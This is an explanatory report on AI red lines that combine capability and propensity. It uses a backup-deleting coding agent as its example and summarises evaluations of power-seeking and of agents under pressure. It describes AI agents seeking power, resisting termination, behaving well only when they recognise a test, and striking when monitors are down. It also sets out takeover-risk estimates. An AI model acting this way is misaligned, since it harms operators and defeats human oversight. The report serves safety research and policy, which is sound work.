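# AI red lines that combine capability and propensity

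## What capability and propensity mean, and why a red line might use both

A red line for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a condition that developers, regulators or governments declare unacceptable in advance, on the understanding that crossing it will stop or restrict the system's development or use. Most proposed red lines concern severe harm, such as an AI system that helps with weapons of mass destruction or that its operators can no longer shut down. Whether a system could cause such harm depends partly on what it can do and partly on what it is inclined to do, which researchers call its capability and its propensity. A composite red line refers to both capability and propensity.

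The meaning of "red line" varies. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defined a red line for its 166 expert participants as "unacceptable model capabilities regardless of mitigations", and noted that no definition is universally accepted. Under this definition, a model could cross a red line without ever having done anything wrong. *AI red lines*, a World Economic Forum article by members of its council on the future of AI, focuses instead on conduct. Its examples are actions that no AI system may take, such as copying itself autonomously or breaking into computers, even to fulfil a legitimate request.

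### Ability, inclination and opportunity

Suppose a software company gives a coding agent access to its servers, which also hold the company's backups. The agent is a language model with tools that let it write, run and test programs without a person approving each step. Could the agent delete the backups, would it, and would anything prevent the loss?

Capability is what a model can do when well prompted, equipped and motivated, whether or not it would do it unprompted. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe capability in terms of the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, and warn that these may differ greatly from what it can do in realistic ones. To measure the coding agent's capability, a tester would tell it to wipe a set of dummy backups, give it the tools, and see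 whether it can find the files, get past the protections and wipe them.

Propensity is how likely a model is to behave in a given way in given circumstances when it could do otherwise. To test it, the tester might fill the disk, give the agent a task that needs more space, and watch what it does, without mentioning deletion. The definition includes "when it could do otherwise" because an agent that isn't capable enough to find the backups will never delete them, so not deleting them is no evidence of a good disposition.

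The circumstances matter just as much. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study largely from the UK AI Security Institute, collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 language models in 11 test scenarios, most of them simulated office work. Each scenario gave the model a chance to do something its users would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended switching the AI off. The first versions typically produced no such behaviour, and the researchers had to rework them to get any. They also independently varied 12 features of the setting. Four of these affected the rate of unsanctioned behaviour most: whether the instructions gave the model a goal, whether they explicitly discouraged misbehaviour, whether they encouraged the model to act independently, and whether the setting put the model's goals in conflict with people's. So a regulator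 can learn little from a statement that the coding agent "deletes backups in one run out of a thousand" without knowing the circumstances of those runs.

The remaining factor is opportunity, which is the access, permissions and gaps in oversight that would let an attempted harm succeed. A coding agent with read-only rights has very little opportunity, while one with an administrator's password at a company with no offline copy of its data has a great deal.

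All three factors appear together in the literature on loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence written for policymakers, says that loss of control requires sufficient capability, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that enables it, and that capability alone is not enough. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) draws a nearly identical list from criminology, where theories of offending tend to agree on motivation, ability and absent or ineffective control.

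The distinction between capability and propensity is less clear than the definitions suggest. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, reproduces a list with "deception" under capabilities and "deceptive alignment" under propensities. *A Behavioural Framework* classifies deception as a way monitoring can fail. For the coding agent, it helps to ask separately whether it can falsify the log that records a deletion and whether it does so without being told to. Anyone drafting a red line on "deception" would have to specify which of these they meant.

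### Where the intent comes from

The practice of pairing the two kinds of test goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper called for dangerous-capability evaluations, to find out whether a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations, to find out whether it has the propensity to do so. It considered two routes to harm, and propensity matters much more in one than in the other.

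In misuse, a person supplies the intent, as when a disgruntled employee tells the coding agent to wipe the backups and it complies. The agent's readiness to refuse is the only disposition that matters here, whether or not it would ever have deleted anything on its own. Shevlane and colleagues include resistance to malicious users among the things an alignment evaluation should look for. But refusal is weak protection, because the employee can present the deletion as routine maintenance, and someone who obtains a copy of the model can retrain it until it stops refusing.

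In harm that the model initiates, no one asks for the damage. An agent might delete backups because it is short of storage space, or because they obstruct a target set in its instructions. This harm depends on the agent's own propensity, so good evidence about that propensity is important for assessing the risk. The World Economic Forum article makes a related distinction between unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours. It argues that rules on use, like most rules for people, work mainly through penalties after the fact, whereas rules on a system's behaviour can also impose design requirements before release.

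A propensity can be harmful without involving a hidden aim. An agent that habitually runs delete commands without checking what they will remove is likely to destroy backups eventually, and the definition of propensity covers this habit. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly avoid the phrase "misaligned behaviour" because much of what they observed could have explanations other than a model holding different values from people. If the agent instead deleted the backups because of a freak software error, its skill at deletion and its usual conduct would have given little warning. Stix and colleagues argue that such malfunctions could lead to loss of control even if developers solved alignment, which puts them largely outside what a composite red line can catch.

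### Why most frameworks began with capability

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires more safeguards or more evidence of safety. It is usually less strict than a red line, since a model may cross it and still be deployed once the safeguards are in place. Capability thresholds are standard in the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found them in nine of twelve company policies.

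This is partly because the early frameworks were mostly about misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by an industry body of large developers, describes the method behind them. Analysts borrow threat modelling from cybersecurity, imagine how an adversary might use a model to cause a catastrophe, and work back to the abilities the adversary would need. If the intent comes from the adversary, it is natural to measure the model's ability. The report treats advanced autonomous behaviour as a newer domain without established methods of assessment.

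*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that limits on risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, would in principle be better than capability thresholds. But it recommends that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of risk are still very unreliable and a model's abilities are easier to evaluate. Evidence about propensity was weaker still. Many of the best-known findings came from scenarios that researchers had adjusted until a model misbehaved. Such scenarios can show that a behaviour is possible but provide little evidence of how often to expect it.

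Law also focuses on capability, though it leaves some room for propensity. According to METR, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are to define risk tiers by capabilities, and the tiers "may additionally incorporate model propensities", so a developer can leave propensity out and still comply with that provision.

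### What a single condition misses

Suppose two coding agents are equally skilled at finding and wiping backups. Over thousands of varied test runs, one stops and asks whenever a deletion looks irreversible, while the other wipes the backups whenever space runs low. A red line based only on capability treats them the same, so the developer must either restrict the careful agent more than necessary or give the reckless one too few safeguards. Koessler and colleagues argue more generally that capability thresholds set without regard to the likelihood of harm can be too strict, because other factors may prevent the harm.

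A red line based on propensity alone has the opposite problem, because it also catches models too weak to cause the harm. Suppose a small model attempts the deletion in one run out of twenty but gets the command wrong every time, while a powerful model attempts it equally often and succeeds. Their propensity scores are the same, but only the powerful model can delete the company's data. A regulator enforcing this line would spend much of its effort on weak models.

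Putting the two conditions side by side gives four cases.

| | Harmful inclination found | No harmful inclination found |
|---|---|---|
| **Able to cause the harm** | Stop or restrict the model until the developer has fixed the behaviour or contained it. | Contested: anything from ordinary release to full safeguards. |
| **Not able to cause the harm** | Correct the training, and treat the finding as a warning about more capable successors. | Routine use, with fresh tests when the model or its tools change. |

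Three of the cells are fairly uncontroversial, at least in principle. An agent that can wipe the backups and does so unasked should not be running on the company's servers. An agent that keeps trying but lacks the skill is a nuisance today, but a stronger model built with the same training methods may have the same habit. An agent with neither the skill nor the habit needs only periodic retesting, since a new tool can suddenly give it the ability.

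People disagree about how a red line should treat a model that is capable of harm but in which testers have found no harmful inclination. One side argues that if model-initiated harm needs both ability and inclination, good evidence that the inclination is missing should count for something, and that a rule that ignores this evidence gives developers less reason to train well-behaved models. The other side argues that testers can only sample circumstances, so they may miss a harmful inclination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that models now regularly recognise evaluation prompts as tests. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test would be classified the same way as one that behaves well everywhere.

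Shevlane and colleagues took a cautious position on this cell. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse, misalignment or both. Releasing it would then require very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance, from alignment evaluations, that it will behave as intended. The developer has to prove that the model behaves well, and doing so does not relax the controls on misuse. Keeping those controls seems right even if one disagrees about who should bear the burden of proof, because an agent that never deletes files on its own initiative can still delete them when a malicious employee tells it to.

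Some researchers doubt that capability or propensity is understood well enough to base a rule on. Stix and colleagues call a framework built on capabilities and propensities "intuitive and ideal" but hard to act on today, because experts have not agreed which ones would lead to loss of control, how they combine, or at what level they become critical. They recommend working on opportunity instead. For the coding agent, that would mean withholding permission to delete backups, which takes little effort and requires no theory of the agent's inclinations. This advice is sound but limited. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that future, highly advanced systems might manipulate people into granting them more access and permissions. Capability and propensity would then matter again.

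### Three composite designs

Proposals that use both conditions combine them in different ways. One kind of line is crossed only when a model is capable enough to cause the harm and also shows a propensity to cause it. Under such a line, the company would withdraw its coding agent if tests showed that the agent can defeat the backup protections and does so unasked more often than a stated rate.

Under an assessment duty, a developer must assess a model's propensities and report the findings once the model reaches a certain capability level. Once the agent can wipe protected backups, the developer must investigate whether it tends to do so, even if every earlier version behaved perfectly.

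A combined score turns the capability and propensity measurements into one number, usually by multiplying them, and the red line is a threshold on that number. A weak agent that often tries to delete backups can then get the same score as a strong agent that rarely tries.

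## Why risk is written as capability times propensity

A combined score multiplies capability by propensity, based on a rule of probability. When a harm requires several things to happen, its probability is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. A complete estimate of risk also needs a figure for how bad the harm would be.

### The chain behind the product

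The software company in the earlier example loses its backups only if the coding agent is able to delete them, attempts to do so, and meets nothing that stops it. The probability of the loss is therefore:

P(harm) = P(able) × P(attempts, given able) × P(not stopped, given an attempt)

These terms correspond only roughly to capability, propensity and opportunity, because access and permissions, which are part of opportunity, also affect whether the agent can make a serious attempt. Multiplying the result by severity gives the expected harm, the average loss per task over a very large number of tasks.

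Suppose the company believes there is an 80% chance that the agent can get past the backup protections. It estimates that an agent with this ability would attempt a deletion in one task out of a thousand, and that its safeguards would miss one attempt in ten. The probability of a successful deletion is then 0.8 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00008, or 8 in 100,000 per task. If losing the backups would cost $2 million, the expected loss is $160 per task.

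Unlike the other two numbers, the 80% expresses the company's uncertainty about whether the agent can delete the backups, which has a fixed answer as long as the tools and protections stay the same. Running more tasks doesn't average this uncertainty out, because every task carries a 1 in 10,000 risk if the agent can delete the backups, and none does if it can't.

The word "given" is essential because the product is exact only if each probability is conditional on the ones before it. Suppose an agent has the tools to delete backups in half of its tasks. It attempts a deletion in 2% of those tasks and never in the rest, so its attempt rate across all tasks is 1%. The company's monitor stopped 90% of attempts in a trial with an older, clumsier agent, but stops only 50% of this agent's attempts. An analyst who multiplies the overall figures gets 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.05% per task. The correct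 figure is ten times higher, at 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.5%.

The analyst's data were accurate, but the attempt rate included tasks in which the agent couldn't delete anything, and the monitor's success rate came from a different agent. To use the formula properly, testers have to measure propensity in situations where the model could cause the harm, and measure safeguards against attempts by an equally capable model.

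### Older versions of the formula

Detectives, at least in fiction, look for a suspect with means, motive and opportunity. Lacking any one of these clears the suspect, just as a single zero makes a product zero.

According to Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment*, the defence analysts' adage that threat equals capability times intent apparently comes from a 1958 article on the Cold War arms race by the political scientist J. David Singer. His formula, "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent", described how threatened a state feels, based on its estimates of a rival's capability and intent. Because the terms are multiplied, a state could reduce the threat its rival perceived to zero either by giving up its weapons or by convincing the rival that it had no wish to use them. Singer preferred to deal with the weapons, and proposed that states transfer them to United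 Nations custody.

The later adage leaves out the words "perception" and "estimated", which makes it easy to mistake a guess about intent for a measurement. Greenhough remarks that the Cold War threat eventually fell to zero because the Soviet Union's collapse removed the intent. But most of the weapons remained, and intent can return.

Criminology has a version that gives more weight to circumstances. In 1979 Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory, which holds that a predatory crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same time and place. They used it to explain why crime in the United States rose after the Second World War even as many of its supposed social causes eased. People were spending more time away from home and household goods were getting lighter, so burglary could rise even if no more people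 were inclined to steal. Similarly, a company that gives a coding agent access to more servers raises the risk even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

The formula most similar to the chain above comes from counterterrorism, where the US Department of Homeland Security has used "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence" to set priorities. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, explain this as the probability of an attack, times the probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs, times the consequence of success. They argue that the formula is a poor guide to dealing with people who plan, and much of their criticism also applies to AI models that do.

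### Planning on capability alone

Military planners have argued for a century about whether to estimate an enemy's intentions at all. Kehm's *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, a 1950s article that the CIA later declassified, describes how the US "capabilities doctrine" arose after the First World War. Under the previous doctrine, an intelligence officer estimated the enemy's mission and used it to deduce what the enemy might do. Critics thought this involved too much clairvoyance. Under the new doctrine, the officer reported what the enemy was able to do, and the commander weighed each possible plan against all of those capabilities. A commander can change his mind much faster than an army can be built. Just before the Second World War, an instructor at the army's staff school defended the doctrine with the example of a general who had changed his mind four times in one day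 and issued three different orders.

In the formula, planning on capability alone means setting the probability of an attempt to one. If the true probability is one in fifty, the risk estimate is fifty times too high. A Colonel Kirtland, whose article Kehm was answering, objected to the doctrine partly for this reason. He argued that a commander who must be ready for everything the enemy could do needs a preponderance of force and will always decide conservatively. Kehm found serious weaknesses in these arguments but accepted the main conclusion that planners should consider both capabilities and intentions. He also pointed out that the doctrine already told intelligence officers to say which capabilities the enemy was more likely to use, if they had evidence for it, which both camps tended to forget.

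Decisions still depend on judgments about intentions even when the analysis leaves them out. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter of historical review, says that virtually all of the effort to collect and analyse intelligence on the Soviet military went into capabilities. Analysts still made judgments about intentions, but more often as assumptions than as explicit findings, and some estimates relied on the worst case instead of, or alongside, the most likely one. Explicit judgments of intent have a different weakness. *In the Eye of the Beholder*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argues that perceptual biases and organisational interests influence which signs of an adversary's intentions leaders and intelligence agencies find credible. Two honest assessors can therefore reach different conclusions about the same conduct.

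The military argument applies only partly to AI. A model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same until someone trains it again, so in one respect its inclinations are steadier than a general's. Its behaviour can still change considerably with its instructions, as Järviniemi and colleagues found. Its abilities can also grow in an afternoon if someone connects it to a new tool. Kehm similarly wrote that an army's capabilities hold only under given conditions and are "a moving picture, not a still photograph". There is a better reason to begin with capability in AI, which is that testers can measure it more reliably than propensity. Setting the probability of an attempt to one is then a deliberate safety margin for when the evidence about propensity is poor. This margin has serious drawbacks if the model is in fact well behaved.

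### Small chances over many tasks

A company may run the same model millions of times, so a probability per task can give a misleading impression of safety. If the chance of a harmful event in one task is p, the chance of getting through that task safely is 1 − p. If the tasks are independent, the chance of getting through n of them safely is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one harmful event is:

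1 − (1 − p)^n

If an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on each task, the chance that it never happens in a million tasks is (0.999999)^1,000,000, or about 0.37. That leaves a 63% chance that it happens at least once. The chance is below 100% even though the expected number of events is one, because some runs of a million tasks will have no events and others will have two or three.

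| Tasks at a one-in-a-million risk | Expected number of events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Aviation has long set its limits with this arithmetic in mind. Koessler and colleagues report that the US standard allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. At that rate, a million flight-hours carry a 0.1% chance of such a failure.

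Tests of AI propensities have been much too small to establish rates like these. *SysAdmin* gave seven models a total of 2,800 system administration tasks on a simulated computer and looked for power-seeking, such as an agent granting itself administrator rights that its task didn't require. After correcting for errors by the automated judges, it estimated rates from 0 to about 5% per model. If every model had a true rate of one in a million, the chance of seeing at least one case in all 2,800 tasks would be about 0.3%, and at one in ten thousand it would be 24%. An experiment of this size can distinguish a model that misbehaves in one task out of twenty from one that rarely does, but it can't show whether the second model's rate is low enough for a million tasks.

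Failures may also not be independent, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same way. Suppose the million tasks come in 1,000 batches of 1,000 nearly identical tasks, and whatever triggers a deletion in one task triggers it throughout the batch. The expected number of deletions is still one, but the chance of any deletion falls from 63% to about 0.1%, and if it happens, the company suffers 1,000 deletions at once. A record with no deletions is therefore weaker evidence that the risk is low. The harm may also be more severe, since a company that could recover from one lost backup might not recover from a thousand.

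Expected harm over a year is the number of tasks, times the probability of harm per task, times the severity. If a company gives its agent ten times as much work and changes nothing else, the agent's propensity has to fall to a tenth to keep the expected harm constant. If the agent also gains access to data worth ten times as much, the propensity has to fall to a hundredth. A new model that behaves as well as its predecessor will therefore pose more risk if people rely on it more. Better safeguards can offset some of this increase by lowering another factor.

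This calculation treats one loss of $10 million as equal to ten losses of $1 million. That may be acceptable for ordinary business losses, but for an irreversible catastrophe, a regulator could reasonably require propensity to fall more than tenfold when severity rises tenfold.

### How capability changes the other factors

The examples so far have changed one factor and held the others fixed. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) lists, as one weakness of the counterterrorism formula, that it doesn't adjust for correlations between the factors. With AI these correlations are probably strong, because capability affects every other factor in the chain.

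*Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes several ways that greater capability could increase risk. More capable models may be more likely to deceive their developers strategically and work against them, which the post calls egregious misalignment. One reason is that they can do more reasoning without writing it out, so developers have less chance of noticing a harmful aim and training it away. People will also use more capable models for more work, with more freedom and less checking, because doing so is productive. And more capable models are better at harmful acts such as quietly sabotaging computer security or escaping the developer's control.

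These mechanisms raise propensity, opportunity and capability together. Because risk is the product of these three probabilities, it would be 27 times as high if each of them tripled. A company that measured only the growth in capability would expect the risk to triple.

The post gives guesses, which are not based on measurements and which its author calls very uncertain, about the risk from AI systems that speed up AI research and development. They assume that the developer makes no special effort against hidden misalignment but still does whatever is useful for other reasons. For systems that make this research three times as fast, the guessed risk is about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. It rises to about 5% for systems that make the research ten times as fast, and to 25% for systems just able to automate it fully. This hundredfold increase illustrates how steeply risk could rise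 with capability. The author expects substantially lower risk if models keep reasoning in text that people can read.

For harm caused by carelessness, though, propensity may well fall as capability rises. A more capable coding agent is less likely to delete backups because it misread an instruction or forgot to check what a command would remove. Multiplying capability by propensity is still valid, as long as testers measure the new model's propensity instead of reusing its predecessor's.

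Concealment is more troublesome because it distorts the measurement of propensity. Suppose two agents both have a true attempt rate of 5%. The weaker one has a 20% chance of succeeding and hides nothing from the testers. The stronger one has a 90% chance of succeeding and hides nine-tenths of its propensity, either by behaving well when it recognizes a test or by making its attempts look like mistakes. The testers record attempt rates of 5% and 0.5%. Multiplying these by the chances of success gives 1% for the weaker agent and 0.45% for the stronger one, so the stronger agent looks safer even though its true figure is 4.5%.

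In this example, measured propensity falls as capability rises, purely because of the hiding. Negative correlations also cause problems in risk matrices, the tables organisations use to combine ratings for frequency and severity. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, a matrix can lead to decisions that are worse than random.

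Brown and Cox describe another way the factors can depend on each other, in which an attacker waits until success is likely. The more patient the attacker, the fewer the attacks and the higher the share that succeed, so neither probability means much unless we know the attacker's rule for when to strike. A coding agent with a similar rule might attempt a deletion only when the monitor is down. If the monitor is down for 1% of tasks and the agent attempts a deletion in each of those tasks, its attempt rate is 1%. A company that knows its monitor usually misses one attempt in ten would multiply 1% by 10% and estimate that deletions succeed in 0.1% of tasks. The true figure is close to 1%, because almost none of these attempts meets a working monitor. The attempt rate alone would not distinguish this agent from one that tries at random and usually gets caught.

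Pooled data can mislead for a related reason. In an invented example from Brown and Cox, type B attacks are about twice as likely to succeed as type A attacks, both for elite attackers (91% against 50%) and for ordinary ones (10% against 5%). But elite attackers carried out most of the type A attacks and ordinary attackers nearly all of the type B attacks, so the pooled success rates are 46% for type A and only 11% for type B. A defender who saw only the pooled rates would strengthen the defences against type A. If that pushed attackers to switch to type B, their success rate would roughly double. A company could make the same mistake in choosing between two monitors if it had tried one mostly on its strongest agents and the other mostly on its weakest.

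How much these objections matter depends on what produces the harmful behaviour. Brown and Cox consider traditional risk assessment appropriate for earthquakes and engineered systems, which don't study the defences against them. An agent that deletes backups out of a careless habit is like a faulty machine, and a rate measured in varied, realistic tests should predict its behaviour reasonably well. An agent that waits for a good opportunity to cause harm is more like the patient attacker. A developer who doesn't know which kind of agent it has can't assume that simply multiplying capability by propensity is good enough.

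Their alternative is for the defender to list every attack probability consistent with what it knows, rather than rely on a single best estimate, and choose the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across that range. For a coding agent, this would mean testing a safeguard against every attempt rate that the evidence doesn't rule out, including rates well above the one in the test report. If the evidence rules out very little, the range extends nearly to one, and the developer again has to plan based on capability. Good evidence about propensity narrows the range and allows a less costly defence.

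### When a person supplies the intent

In misuse the chain starts with someone else's decision:

P(harm) = P(someone tries) × P(model complies, given a request) × P(the help is enough, given compliance) × P(not stopped, given an attempt)

When someone asks a model to do something harmful, the risk depends little on the model's own goals and mostly on how readily it complies. A combined score based on how often the model deletes backups unprompted would therefore rate an obedient model as safe, no matter how readily it deleted them on request.

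An average compliance rate also understates the risk from a determined person. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 500 wordings has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the person learns from each refusal and probably needs fewer attempts.

Another calculation from Brown and Cox shows what happens when an attacker can investigate the options first. A terrorist can choose between two plans, one with a 60% chance of success and one with a 30% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded undefended. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its toll to 100,000, or partly against both, cutting either toll to 200,000. If the terrorist can find out in advance whether the better plan will work, and will switch if it won't, concentrating the defence on that plan saves an expected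 540,000 lives, while spreading it saves 576,000. Concentrating would be the right choice if the terrorist were certain to try the better plan. Someone misusing an AI model can often investigate in this way with little effort, by trying a request and seeing the response. That is a reason to spread safeguards across different routes to the same harm, even routes that look unlikely at first.

Estimating misuse risk also requires a baseline. Criminals could attack computers before language models existed, so the risk from a model is how much it raises the probability of harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a limit on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. To apply this limit, an analyst has to estimate the probability of harm with and without the model and subtract one from the other. When the model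 itself initiates the harm, the baseline is usually zero, because there would be no attempt without the model.

### Multiplying ratings

The calculations above used probabilities, but many real assessments use ratings such as "low", "medium" and "high", convert them to 1, 2 and 3, and multiply those numbers. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains why the result has no fixed meaning. Ratings form an ordinal scale, which records only the order of the levels. "Medium" is higher than "low", but scoring them 2 and 1 doesn't make it twice as high. Probabilities can be meaningfully multiplied because they form a ratio scale, on which 4% is twice 2%.

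In one of Krisper's examples, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On four-point scales, the car gets 2 for the size of each leak and 3 for frequency, which multiply to 6. The plane gets 4 for size and 1 for frequency, which multiply to 4. The car therefore ranks as the bigger problem, although it loses about 26 litres a year and the plane loses 200.

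The choice of numbers can also reverse a comparison between AI models. Suppose assessors rate one model "very high" on capability and "very low" on propensity, and another "low" on capability and "medium" on propensity. If the five levels are numbered 1 to 5, the scores are 5 × 1 = 5 and 2 × 3 = 6, so the less capable model counts as riskier. Krisper notes that some scales use 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for the same five levels. With those numbers, the same judgments give scores of 16 × 1 = 16 and 2 × 4 = 8, so the more capable model counts as riskier. A red line at a score of 10 would stop the more capable model under the second numbering but neither model under the first.

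A scale that starts at zero creates a further problem, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. That is the right result when the propensity is truly zero. If the coding agent would never attempt a deletion, its skill at deletion wouldn't matter unless someone told it to delete something. But testers who give a propensity rating of zero usually mean that they found no harmful behaviour in their tests. Multiplying by that zero treats the lack of a finding as proof of safety, however capable the model is.

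Even without zeros, coarse ratings discard much of the information needed to set a red line. Cox's paper on risk matrices calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. The problem is severe for propensity, because the rates that matter may differ by factors of a thousand. If "very low" covers everything below one attempt in a thousand tasks, it includes both an agent that would delete the backups about once in a million tasks and one that would delete them several hundred times in a million.

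Replacing the labels with percentages doesn't by itself avoid these problems. A capability score of 60% may be the share of benchmark questions that a model answered correctly, not the probability that it could carry out a particular harm. Any combined score, including the loss-of-control score from Tsinghua University, raises the same question of whether its inputs are probabilities of events in one chain or marks on separate tests that happen to use the same range of numbers.

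## Measuring the two conditions and combining them in one score

A combined score is only as meaningful as the measurements behind it. An agent that doesn't delete the backups may be unable to, or may not have noticed that it could, so a test of propensity has to rule out both explanations.

### Giving every model the means

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) deals with this by making the harmful act very easy. Each model plays an agent with a task and two tools that could complete it. The safe tool requires the agent to gather some information first, while the dangerous one needs no inputs. Both tools are simulated, so a model can choose the dangerous one even if it couldn't really break into a server or design a pathogen. The instructions name the dangerous tool, describe the damage it would do, and forbid its use.

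The safe tool then fails every time. The error message attributes the failure to the system behind the tool, so the agent doesn't spend its turns debugging. The agent can keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool. If it doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives messages that increase the pressure through 12 levels, with up to 12 turns at each. The messages come in six kinds: deadlines, financial losses, shrinking resources, threats to the agent's own survival, offers of more power, and hints that nobody is checking.

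The benchmark tests each of its 979 scenarios under six kinds of pressure, making 5,874 test cases. The cases use 6,648 tools and cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and "self-proliferation", in which an AI system copies itself or extends its reach. A model's score is the share of cases in which it uses the forbidden tool at any point. The results for six of the 12 models, all since superseded, show how much the score depends on the circumstances.

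| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look the same without pressure, but under pressure Claude uses the forbidden tool in an eighth of the cases and Gemini in more than three quarters. A regulator who had seen only the results without pressure would have put both models in the same class.

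The last column gives results from tests that changed only the tool's name. In one case, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" became "enable_direct_log_access_mode", with the same function and warnings. For o4-mini, such changes nearly quadrupled the score. Some of the good behaviour in the middle column was therefore a reaction to alarming words. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026), a study of AI assistants in civic disputes, similarly argues that a test can't show how a model would behave under subtler pressure if it uses only openly manipulative requests and counts every refusal as safe.

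Sehwag and colleagues could not have measured propensity by asking the models whether the dangerous tool was allowed. When they did ask, the models correctly answered no in more than 99% of cases on average.

They also compared each model's score under pressure with its rating on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation was about 0.10, and they concluded that propensity is largely separate from general capability. This matters for composite red lines because there would be little reason to measure propensity if capability already predicted it. But 12 models are too few to establish the claim, since a measured correlation of 0.10 in a sample that size is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The comparison does show that high capability doesn't guarantee good conduct, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was near the top of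 the leaderboard and had the worst score under pressure.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79% is the chance that it uses a prohibited method at least once in up to 156 turns, in a situation where the permitted method never works. Percentages like this shouldn't be used as the probability of an attempt in the risk formula. To convert them to a rate per task, an analyst would need to know how often deployed agents end up in such situations. Sehwag and colleagues call their method a stress test, which is useful for comparing models and finding weak points but doesn't predict how often models will fail in use.

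### Watching for power-seeking in ordinary work

*SysAdmin* comes closer to measuring a rate per task, because its agents do fairly normal work and can finish most of it honestly. Each agent administers a simulated Linux server and works through ten tasks in one long conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. It must write down its reasoning with every command. Another language model then reads the record and flags any action that went beyond the task to gain access, resources or protection from shutdown. An example would be setting up a secure login service as asked, but quietly adding the agent's own key.

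Järviniemi and colleagues report that propensity research is often criticized as anecdotal and lacking proper controls. *SysAdmin* has two kinds of control. The first varies the setting. Some agents read that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of their tests, some read that reviewers would look for shortcuts, some read both, and some read neither. The second checks the judge. In 40 extra runs, agents were instructed to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40. A low rate in the main experiment therefore can't be due to a judge that never flags anything.

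In the main experiment, the judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks. Human reviewers upheld 40 of these, or 1.4% of all tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate at 5.56%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 1.54% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1.03%, while Grok 4 Fast had none. The threat of termination didn't raise the overall rate. The judge flagged 14 tasks in the plain condition, 7 with the threat alone, and 15 in each of the other two. With counts this small, the differences could easily be due to chance.

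Even here, ability and inclination were hard to separate. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of upcoming tasks and often started the next one without being told to, guessing what it involved. The judge counted some of this as power-seeking, although the researchers attributed it to confusion. Grok 4 Fast, by contrast, gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns and finished at most 43% of its work. It never opened the folder that contained the tests, so it had little opportunity to cheat on them. A stronger or more persistent successor might misbehave more often. Across all the models, power-seeking occurred in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of tasks that took five or fewer.

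The definition of power-seeking made an even bigger difference. In some runs, the researchers sent the agent a security alert, with the correct code, ordering it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts as attempts at manipulation, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. *SysAdmin* defines power-seeking to include evading oversight and resisting termination, yet it records these refusals separately, as "resistance to goal modification". One reason to separate them is that the alerts to Claude arrived as ordinary user messages, and an agent that obeyed every such message would be easy to hijack. But Opus 4.6's classification under a red line on "resisting human control" would depend heavily on whether the refusals counted.

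### Putting a propensity on a scale

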